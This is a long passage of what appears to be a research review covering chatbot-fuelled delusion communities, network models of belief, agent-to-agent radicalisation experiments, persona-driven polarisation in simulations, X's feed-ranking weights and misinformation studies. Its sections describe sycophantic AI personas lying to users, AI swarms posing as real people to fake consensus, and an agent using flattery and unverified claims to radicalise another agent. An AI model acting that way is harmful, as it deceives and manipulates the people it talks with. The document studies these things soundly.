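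Some people left the communities before August 2025, most often because a persona told them too blatant a lie. The communities became quieter that month, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August. Users campaigned for its return and succeeded within days. According to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, OpenAI also promised to make its less sycophantic successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier" after complaints. So these beliefs could weaken, but members also had some power to preserve the system that supported them.

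### When neighbours correct an error, and when they spread it

Most models of delusional spirals include one user and one chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, add other people. Each person in their network has a belief H, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so zero means even odds and a positive number means leaning towards the falsehood. For an ordinary person i, the belief changes at the rate

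h(H_i) + J × Σ(H_j − H_i) + noise.

The term h is a personal drift representing the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. The sum runs over the person's neighbours in the network, and J is the strength of the pressure to conform. Each neighbour pulls the person towards their own belief, whether or not it is true. Someone who begins to doubt a false belief will therefore feel pressure to return to it if most of her neighbours still hold it, while informed neighbours will help her give it up.

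Ghosh and colleagues then give some of the best-connected positions to "teachers", who ignore social pressure and move towards the truth at a constant speed. In simulations of 1,000 people, the group stayed in error without teachers but escaped it when 5 per cent of its members were teachers.

The teachers' connections explain much of their influence. In the kind of network the researchers mainly use, a few people have far more connections than everyone else. The best-connected 5 per cent have about 22 per cent of all connections under the researchers' formula, compared with about 5 per cent for a random 5 per cent of people.

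With the settings used in the paper's main illustration, its averaged equation implies that a group without teachers settles at about 77 per cent confidence in the falsehood. Teachers with 22 per cent of the connections would need to be about 90 per cent sure of the truth to bring the average person back to 50 per cent confidence, while teachers chosen at random would need to be more than 99.99 per cent sure.

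The researchers also compare having a few teachers who learn quickly with having many who learn slowly, keeping the product of the teachers' share of connections and their learning speed fixed. A few fast learners do better if the teachers start out more mistaken than the average person is at the group's tipping point, while many slow learners do better if the teachers start out closer to the truth than that.

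These results depend on strong assumptions. The researchers assume that the teachers find the truth, without explaining how. They also assume that the teachers' pull grows as their views move further from everyone else's, whereas real people may stop listening to someone who disagrees with them that much. The formula for the tipping point is least accurate in networks where a person's friends mostly know each other, as is probably the case in a closed forum. The paper shows how well-placed neighbours could correct an error, but it has no data on real people, so it can't show how often this happens.

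### Simulated majorities

The same equations would apply to hubs that moved steadily towards a falsehood. Someone could try to create such hubs with an *AI swarm*, a large set of coordinated AI accounts that pose as separate people. The result would be what the UN panel calls synthetic consensus.

In the network model, a swarm's strength would depend on its share of connections, so ten thousand accounts without followers would have no effect. Outside the model, even unknown accounts might influence people who see them agree with one another. Suppose half of Alder's residents privately doubt their water, but forty accounts that claim to be local mock anyone who suggests a laboratory test. The doubters may each conclude they are alone and keep quiet, in which case the swarm would have damaged common knowledge without changing anyone's opinion of the water.

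The spiral communities demonstrate part of this. AI personas wrote large numbers of posts, which many accounts spread across a wide range of subreddits. But real users ran those accounts and often presented the personas as AI, and Lopez reports that ordinary subreddits shut the posts down quickly. A hidden operator would need accounts that seemed unrelated, sounded convincing in conversation and kept an audience. That such a swarm could make a whole public misjudge its own majority is a forecast. A count of fake accounts is only evidence of an attempt, so researchers would need to test the forecast by measuring what people think others believe before and after they encounter the swarm.

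### AI agents that make each other more extreme

A belief could also spread between AI agents before people hear of it. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, tested whether one agent could make another more extreme. Both agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers created 3,309 characters for the target agent to play, each with attributes taken from one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey.

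The other agent, the influencer, first identified a belief that mattered to the target, for example that time outdoors improves well-being. The target also chose an unimportant belief from a list, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches." In a 30-turn conversation, the influencer then tried to make the target more extreme about one of the two. In the control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

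Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was and how it felt about supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give to the belief, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war for the belief. They kept these questions out of the conversation so the answers would not influence later turns.

The influencer raised all six measures compared with the controls, even for unimportant beliefs. Support for violent protest rose only slightly, and only after about ten turns. The effects were larger for beliefs the target already cared about. Part of that difference existed before the influencer began persuading, but it grew during the conversation. Related beliefs also became more extreme, while the unimportant belief changed little.

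With the important beliefs, the researchers also tried specific tactics, including flattery, emotional support, unverified claims and criticism of opponents. All worked better than neutral discussion, but none was best on every measure, so sycophancy was one of several effective tactics.

The main result held for two other open models. But answers about going to war depended on how the researchers worded the question, and the target sometimes replied that it was a neutral AI without feelings or money. In a few conversations, an agent confused a belief's supporters with its opponents. The researchers did not test whether the targets would keep their new positions when someone challenged them.

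Seckin and colleagues say that the experiment does not show how AI affects people. They are more concerned about personal agents that imitate their users' opinions. Another agent might exploit those opinions to obtain private information or money, or to pass a more extreme belief back to the user. The experiment supports the first step, one agent influencing another, but it involved only two agents at a time and no human users.

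### How the writing of personas can create polarisation

Researchers often build artificial societies from characters like these. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested how much the results depend on each character's persona, the text that describes it. They based the personas on respondents to a 2020 American election survey. A full persona might include the statements "You are a strong Democrat" and "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020", along with lists of people and groups the character loves or hates.

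In the main experiment, 500 agents used an imitation of Twitter for 5,000 steps. At each step, an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a headline or do nothing. After reposting, it could follow the post's author. The researchers repeated the experiment after removing the lists of loves and hates, then the party labels, then the votes. They kept each agent's ideology and main political concerns, and did not change the platform.

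When the agents had full personas, almost none followed anyone from the other party. As the researchers removed the partisan statements from the personas, cross-party ties became much more common and approached the 21.5 per cent that an earlier study found among American state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the agents' public profiles had little effect, so the private instructions mattered more than what the agents knew about each other.

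The agents were polarised before they interacted. When they rated the two parties from 0 to 100, the gap was about 15 points larger than among the survey respondents they were based on. Every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Removing the loves and hates from the personas corrected the ratings but did not affect these judgements, and no version of the personas matched all the evidence from real people.

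Michailidis and colleagues suggest that surveys record where people stand but often not how much they care. Someone may have a firm opinion about a party but seldom think about it, while a language model may treat each statement in a persona as an instruction to follow constantly. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the personas did not reduce political polarisation.

This finding most directly weakens earlier simulations that gave agents similar personas and concluded that social networks drift towards polarisation by themselves. One of them, by Larooij and Törnberg in 2025, supplied the platform that Michailidis and colleagues used. The finding is also a reason for caution about the simulated Reddit users in the lock-in study, who were instructed to take a clear stance. It is less of a problem for the main result of Seckin and colleagues, because their control conversations used the same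 kind of personas, though those personas may have exaggerated the size of the effects. The network equations and Lopez's observations of real users do not depend on personas.

Even with better personas, a simulation can mislead if researchers measure only one kind of polarisation. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies with different mixes of personality. Societies with less varied personalities had a narrower range of opinions but were more divided into separate camps, and their agents had less contact with those who disagreed. If researchers measured only the spread of opinion, such a society would look moderate, even if its members were all confirming the same mistake.

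## What engagement-based feeds do to outrage and political attitudes

Results from simulated societies depend heavily on how researchers write the characters, but studies of social media feeds have evidence from real users. Twitter, now X, began ranking posts with machine learning in 2016. Researchers have since compared its ranked feed several times with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. They tested whether ranking by engagement shows people more hostile posts, and whether those posts change what people think about politics and each other.

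### How a feed scores a post

In symbols, the weighted total by which an engagement-based feed sorts its posts is:

score = Σ (w_a × p_a)

Here a is an action such as liking or replying, p_a is the predicted probability that a given user will take it, and w_a is the weight the company gives it. The sum runs over all the actions.

X is the only major social network to open parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In its documentation, X says a model based on Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company, makes the predictions. Researchers complained that the code X published in January 2026 did little to explain how the platform works. A much larger release in August included the settings that weigh different signals, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are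 ranked, filtered*.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

Suppose a resident of Birch, the town that cannot agree about its water, could see either of two posts. One calmly explains how to choose a filter, and the model gives her a 10 per cent chance of liking it and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying. The other accuses the opposing party's voters of poisoning children. She has only a 4 per cent chance of liking that one, but a 3 per cent chance of replying. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are:

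- Calm post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.075
- Divisive post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17

The divisive post ranks higher whether her reply would be grateful or furious. A small chance that she will report the post could reverse the order. If that chance is one in 2,000, the penalty is 0.117, which lowers the divisive post's score to 0.053. But people have little reason to report an attack on a group they already dislike, so the penalty probably protects readers from insults to their own side better than it protects their opponents.

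JOPR explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Some users therefore concluded wrongly that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 / 0.5 = 468. X then adjusts the total. For example, it takes a quarter off the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow and reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author. None of the adjustments that JOPR describes depends on whether a post is true, although a separate system can hide posts altogether.

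X has changed its weights before. In the first version of the 2023 formula, a reply was worth 54 times as much as a like, based on figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a later reading of the 2023 code by ernests, puts the ratio at 27. It is now 10, which should help calmer posts if the model's other predictions stay the same.

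Another weight rewards time spent looking at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that rewarding passive attention promotes things people can't help staring at but would never share. X's current formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of viewing, so twenty seconds would add 0.08, more than the calm post's total score in the example. JOPR cautions that the raw weights don't show how much each term contributes in practice.

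They also don't show what the model has learned about people. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and emotional content, and that a model trained on those reactions will learn to favour such accounts. This is plausible, but nobody could confirm it by reading the weights.

Outsiders know less about the other large platforms. According to a press report in December 2021, TikTok's system estimated how long each user would watch a video and the chances of a like or a comment. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions". A like then earned one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was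 rewarding outrage. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative.

That figure is only the team's estimate. If it is right, ranking changes what people write as well as what they see. An experiment that gives some users a different feed would then miss part of the effect, because both groups would be reading posts written to suit the algorithm.

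### Outrage, hostility, partisanship and falsehood

Critics of feeds often treat several kinds of material as one. Four invented posts about Birch's water show the differences:

- "The council hid the test results from us for two years" expresses *outrage*, or moral anger, and may well be true.
- "That party's voters would poison children to save money" expresses *out-group animosity*, which is hostility towards a group the writer does not belong to.
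- "Water companies should be publicly owned" is *partisan*, in the sense that it leans to one side of politics, but it is calm and attacks nobody.
- "Boiling removes arsenic" is false, and is unlikely to make anyone angry.

A ranked feed can promote uncivil content while demoting content from untrustworthy sources. In a study with Meta during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources.

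*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) measured how much further legislators' posts travelled when Twitter ranked users' feeds. The comparison group was the 1 per cent of users Twitter kept on a chronological feed when it introduced ranking, which later included nearly two million daily active accounts. In six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. But far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. The researchers worked at Twitter or as consultants to it, and they didn't establish why the right gained more.

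The experiments on outrage and attitudes did not check whether posts were true. Separate research examines how false content spreads and what harm it does.

### What ranking adds to a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that engagement-based ranking promotes hostility. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They rated each tweet's emotions and politics, and said how it made them feel.

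The ranked tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than the chronological ones and expressed 0.24 standard deviations more out-group animosity. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets showed a similar pattern, so these differences don't depend only on participants' perceptions. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

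Milli and colleagues tested whether the algorithm gives people what they want by asking participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Someone who follows angry accounts may like the angriest posts best, and ranking may only be better than a chronological feed at finding them. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. So on politics, at least, the algorithm favored tweets that people said they wanted less.

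The researchers then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the ranked feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also included fewer tweets from political opponents, and it did not significantly change how people felt about either side. A feed that people would choose for themselves could therefore be more pleasant and still separate them further from their political opponents.

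Each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had already picked half of them. A platform with millions of posts might therefore find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they avoided most of the side effect.

The study measured people's reactions to single tweets moments after they read them. It shows what ranking adds to a feed at one point in time, but not whether it had a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes.

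### Switching the algorithm off, and on

In the study with Meta, Guess and colleagues looked for longer-lasting changes by moving a random sample of users from the ranked feed to the chronological one for three months. The study had more than 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People who lost the ranked feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Neither did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other.

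This result is strong evidence that turning off ranking for a few months does little to change adults' politics. It is weaker evidence that ranking never had an effect, because the participants had already been using ranked feeds. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election, so the feed in the study may have been milder than usual.

X allowed a different test, because users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment there in the summer of 2023 without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 Americans who completed it, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay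 on it. Some people therefore switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, some switched the other way, and the rest kept the feed they had.

| Outcome at the end (per cent) | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities matching those of Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
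| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on all three opinions. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the three opinions. A small sample can't explain the lack of effect, since the "off" comparison included about three times as many people as the "on" comparison. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation.

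The content of the feeds helps explain the shift. The researchers used a browser extension to record what some participants saw, or would have seen, on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common on the ranked feed, compared with 3 per cent for liberal posts. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common there, while the share of posts from news organisations was 11 per cent, down from about 27 per cent on the other feed.

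The drop in news may harm shared truth more than the shift in opinion does. People on opposite sides can still agree on what happened if they read some of the same reporting, but X was replacing much of that reporting with posts from activists, mostly on the reader's own side. Gauthier and colleagues did not test what participants knew, so this is only a possible harm.

The effects also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The sample was too small to establish that difference. If the difference is real, the algorithm moved the parties' supporters further apart on the issues without making them dislike each other more.

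### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the explanation is the accounts people follow. Someone who switches to the algorithmic feed sees posts from unfamiliar activists, follows some of them, and then sees more of their posts. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still follows those accounts. Likewise, a long-time user of the algorithmic feed who switches it off still sees posts from the people he discovered through it.

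The recorded feeds support this. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds than people who had never switched. The same explanation would fit Meta's result, because that study also switched off a feed that had influenced people's choices for years. It would also mean that Milli and colleagues underestimated the total effect of ranking, because earlier ranking had already influenced the chronological feed they used for comparison.

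The accounts people kept following probably aren't the whole explanation. In the table, only about one in ten long-time users followed any conservative account, so unless the researchers' classification missed many such accounts, most people who switched the algorithm off had none to keep following. People may also keep their new opinions after the posts that changed their minds are gone.

People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users. In this study they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the newcomers' opinions were close to those of people who had used it all along, as the table shows. This is only a hint that the algorithm itself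 was responsible, because the comparison is not randomised.

A better test would assign people to a feed on the day they join a platform and follow their attitudes for years. Twitter once did something close to this by never giving 1 per cent of its users a ranked feed, but Huszár and colleagues used that group to study whose posts spread, not what users believed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

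Switching between feeds changes many things at once. To isolate the effect of hostility, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered posts within X's ranked feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). During the 2024 election campaign, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least a modest amount of politics. The participants used X through a browser extension for ten days.

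A language model scored each political post on eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The researchers left all feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group.

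| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure compared with controls | −91.2 per cent | +23.1 per cent |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, on a scale of 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the changes in warmth equal roughly three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The changes are still small, at two points out of 100 over a week, and the margins of error only just exclude zero. The researchers measured warmth the day after the experiment, so they don't know how long the changes lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then.

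Gauthier and colleagues tested people for seven weeks and found no change in affective polarisation, unlike Piccardi and colleagues. This may be because Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all hostile posts from some feeds, while Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, which may have changed the level of hostility much less. But adding only 23 per cent more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91 per cent, which suggests that the amount of hostility isn't all that matters.

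The participants and the timing may also have mattered. Piccardi and colleagues studied committed partisans in an election summer, who had plenty of politics in their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues also included independents and people who used X only several times a month, in a year without a presidential election. Feelings towards the other party may change quickly after a few angry posts and then return to normal. If so, a survey after several weeks of ordinary use would miss the change. Nobody has yet repeated the re-ranking for long enough to find out.

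The two experiments also tested different things. Together they suggest that hostility in a feed can make people feel less warmly towards the other party, but that X's algorithm in 2023 did not detectably do so compared with a chronological feed.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than others, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Perhaps ranking promotes hostility largely by promoting politics. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because they found much more anger in the ranked feed even when they compared only political tweets. A post can also be angry without meeting the stricter test for hostility that Piccardi and colleagues used.

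### Outrage without an algorithm

Some researchers think feeds get too much of the blame. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal social network for AI agents that could post, repost and follow each other. Even without a complex ranking algorithm, the agents sorted themselves into partisan groups, a small elite got most of the attention, and polarised voices spread furthest.

The proposed cause is a loop between emotional reactions and the growth of the network. People repost what provokes them, which puts its author in front of new readers. Some of those readers follow the author, so the author's next provocative post starts with a larger audience. If this is right, a chronological feed would not solve the problem, because the order of posts matters less than who is connected to whom. Larooij and Törnberg tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, and found that they brought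 modest improvements at best and made some outcomes worse.

The simulation only weakly supports this view because of the problem Michailidis and colleagues found with partisan personas. Studies of people provide better evidence. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, conservative posts made up 52.4 per cent of the political content that Republicans and independents saw in chronological order, but only 5.4 per cent of what Democrats saw. Ranking raised these shares to 54.2 and 9.3 per cent. The sorting was therefore nearly complete before the algorithm ranked any posts, though earlier ranking may have influenced whom people followed.

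Users' choices and ranking can both contribute. The structural explanation accounts well for why people on the same platform see such different politics, but not for why users' ranked feeds contained angrier political tweets than their chronological feeds, or why users liked those tweets less.

### Re-ranking and European law

If ranking can increase hostility, a platform could also use it to reduce hostility. Piccardi and colleagues present their method as a remedy that companies could adopt without losing much engagement, because moving hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on engagement. But their experiment was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a company that depends on users' attention. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reshared 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per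 cent. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, the method reduced likes by about a sixth and reshares by more than a third.

Re-ranking also depends on what counts as hostile. A true report that a politician tried to overturn an election might express distrust, anger at a party and opposition to working with it. Demoting it would make the feed calmer but leave people less informed. Requiring four features out of eight reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and a government or an owner with political aims could choose a different list. Re-ranking is safer if outsiders can see the rules and check which posts they demote. X's August release only partly allows this, because the company withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, which Kumari says it did to prevent evasion.

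The European Union's Digital Services Act sets rules for feeds without banning engagement-based ranking. Online platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions, and small companies are exempt. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties:

- They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a user's personal data.
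- Every year, they must assess the risks their systems create, including risks to public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- They must give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

A feed without profiling gives users a choice, but it probably won't do much to reduce the effects that Gauthier and colleagues found. Most people in their study had been using the default feed, and those who left it kept their opinions and kept following the same accounts. The duty to reduce risks could achieve more, because it also applies to the default feed. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems, including its switch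 to a Grok-based model.

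## What research on misinformation says about exposure and harm

Researchers call online content *misinformation* if it is false or misleading, and usually *disinformation* if someone spreads it in order to deceive. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy*, argue that disinformation campaigns are undermining the body of knowledge that citizens of a democracy need to share. The argument has four premises:

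1. False content spreads widely.
2. Many people see it.
3. Many of those who see it believe it.
4. Many of those who believe it act on it.

The harm from a false story depends on the size of the population, the share of it that the story reaches, the share of those people who believe it, and the share of believers who act on it. Suppose a story reaches 10 per cent of a population, 30 per cent of those people believe it, and 5 per cent of the believers act on it. It has changed the behaviour of only 0.15 per cent of the population, but that is 150,000 people in a country of 100 million.

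### How far false stories spread

The best-known study of how false news spreads is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They collected about 126,000 cascades from Twitter, each an original tweet and its retweets. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories, which dated from 2006 to 2017. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. People were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a falsehood, even after the researchers adjusted for the original author's followers and activity. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so they didn't explain the difference. The false stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

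A difference in how often people share a story can produce a much larger difference in how many people see it. In a hypothetical example, each person who sees a true story passes it on to an average of 0.5 new people. For each person who sees it first, the story reaches a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 people. If people pass on a false story 70 per cent more often, the average rises to 0.85 and the total to nearly 7.

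Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that the differences in shape between true and false news disappeared when they compared only cascades of the same size. Cascade size may therefore account for those differences. True stories spread through chains of readers just as long as false stories that reach equally many people do. Ugander told Stanford News (2021) that if false news had spread through unusually long chains, platforms could have warned users about stories with such chains.

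The larger problem with the 2018 study is its sample. Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so they never check most ordinary news. Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But these cascades were also rumours, which an algorithm had picked out. The study is good evidence that false rumours spread faster than true ones on Twitter, but it doesn't show that false stories spread faster than news in general.

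In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) tracked 139 of the most popular news articles of late 2019 and early 2020, from both mainstream and fringe outlets. The 102 articles that fact-checkers rated true had about 4.8 million potential exposures each on Twitter, compared with about 450,000 for each of the 37 false or misleading ones. Mainstream outlets start with far larger audiences, which can outweigh any advantage false stories have in being shared.

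Outrage may help misinformation spread. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues examined more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, and classed each link by the quality of the website it led to. In three comparisons on Twitter, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were 1.6 to 2.7 times as high when the link led to a low-quality site. One comparison used only links that the same users had posted, so a difference in audience can't easily explain the result.

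The researchers then showed 730 Americans headlines that fact-checkers had individually rated. People were more willing to share the headlines that provoked outrage, and the effect was the same for true and false ones. Unreliable sources, however, provoke more outrage than reliable ones. In a second experiment, 745 people could generally tell true headlines from false ones, and outrage made no detectable difference to their accuracy. McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that reminding people to think about accuracy may not stop them sharing such material, because they often share it to show where they stand and can defend sharing a falsehood by saying that it would have been outrageous if true.

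### Who sees them

Large view counts mean little without a total for comparison. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, reports that those posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000. It also reports that untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites around that election, and that fake news websites made up 0.1 per cent of Americans' media diet when researchers included television.

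A small minority also accounts for most of the exposure, as these figures from the review show:

| Type of content | People with the most exposure | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 US election | 1 per cent of users | 80 per cent |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts, 2016 | 1 per cent of users | 70 per cent |
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3 per cent of users | 79.8 per cent |
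| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | Under 1 per cent of Americans | 85 per cent |

The typical user therefore sees even less than the averages suggest. These estimates are rough, because most of the studies rate whole websites rather than individual articles and have little data from mobile apps. They also come mainly from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, partly because the platforms put less effort into moderation there. In 2020, only 13 per cent of the hours Facebook devoted to combating false and misleading content went to countries outside the United States.

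The main reply is that a small group can have influence far beyond its size. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to registered American voters and followed them through the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 people, or 0.3 per cent, posted 80 per cent of the links to fake news sites. These people were 58 years old on average, 59 per cent were women, and most seemed to be retweeting by hand.

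About 5.2 per cent of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers". For the average follower, 4.1 per cent of the political news available from the accounts they followed came from fake news sites, compared with 1.7 per cent for the average voter in the study. For 11 per cent of followers, a supersharer was the only source of fake news. But Baribi-Bartov and colleagues measured what was available to followers, not what they read or came to believe.

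A false belief can also damage shared truth even if only a minority holds it. If 5 per cent of Birch's residents become convinced that every water test is a fraud, the town no longer has a test that everyone accepts, even if the other 95 per cent still agree with each other. The low averages are therefore better evidence against shared error across a whole society than against fragmentation.

### Who believes them

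Tokita and colleagues also estimated how many people were likely to believe each article. Within 48 hours of its publication, they asked roughly 90 Americans whether it was true. For each political leaning, they then multiplied the number of Twitter users who might have seen the article by the share of survey respondents who believed it. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives saw an article that 40 per cent of liberals and 10 per cent of conservatives believed, they would count 50 people as receptive.

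By this measure, people were receptive in 5.8 million of the 16.5 million potential exposures to false or misleading articles, or 35 per cent. For true articles the figure was 76 per cent. Counting exposures to false news would therefore overstate belief almost threefold, though a third is still a large share. The method assumes that people see everything posted by the accounts they follow, and that belief depends only on their politics. It also can't show that an article changed anyone's mind, since some readers may have already believed the claim.

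The users receptive to the false articles tended to be on the political extremes and to see the articles early. In simulations, the usual remedies, such as making an article less visible, only modestly reduced how many receptive people saw it, and even less if the platform took more than a few hours to act.

Altay, Berriche and Acerbi argue in *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023) that researchers and journalists also exaggerate how many people hold false beliefs. People share stories for many reasons, including to mock them, so sharing a story doesn't necessarily show belief in it. Surveys that don't offer "don't know" as an answer record guesses as beliefs. Both points are fair criticisms of how believers are counted, but a careful survey could still find many.

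### What people do as a result

Evidence about behaviour is the hardest to get. Budak and colleagues point out that much of the case against social media rests on correlations. People who distrust vaccines, for example, may have done so before they sought out material against them. Budak and colleagues also note that exposure to the Russian accounts in 2016 was not associated with any change in voters' attitudes or behaviour. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reject the conclusion that misinformation is harmless. They dispute the claims that it is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on political or other behaviour.

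An experiment by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, published in *Science* in 2024, supports part of each side's claim. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict how persuasive each of 13,206 Facebook links would be, then combined these predictions with the number of people who had viewed each link in early 2021.

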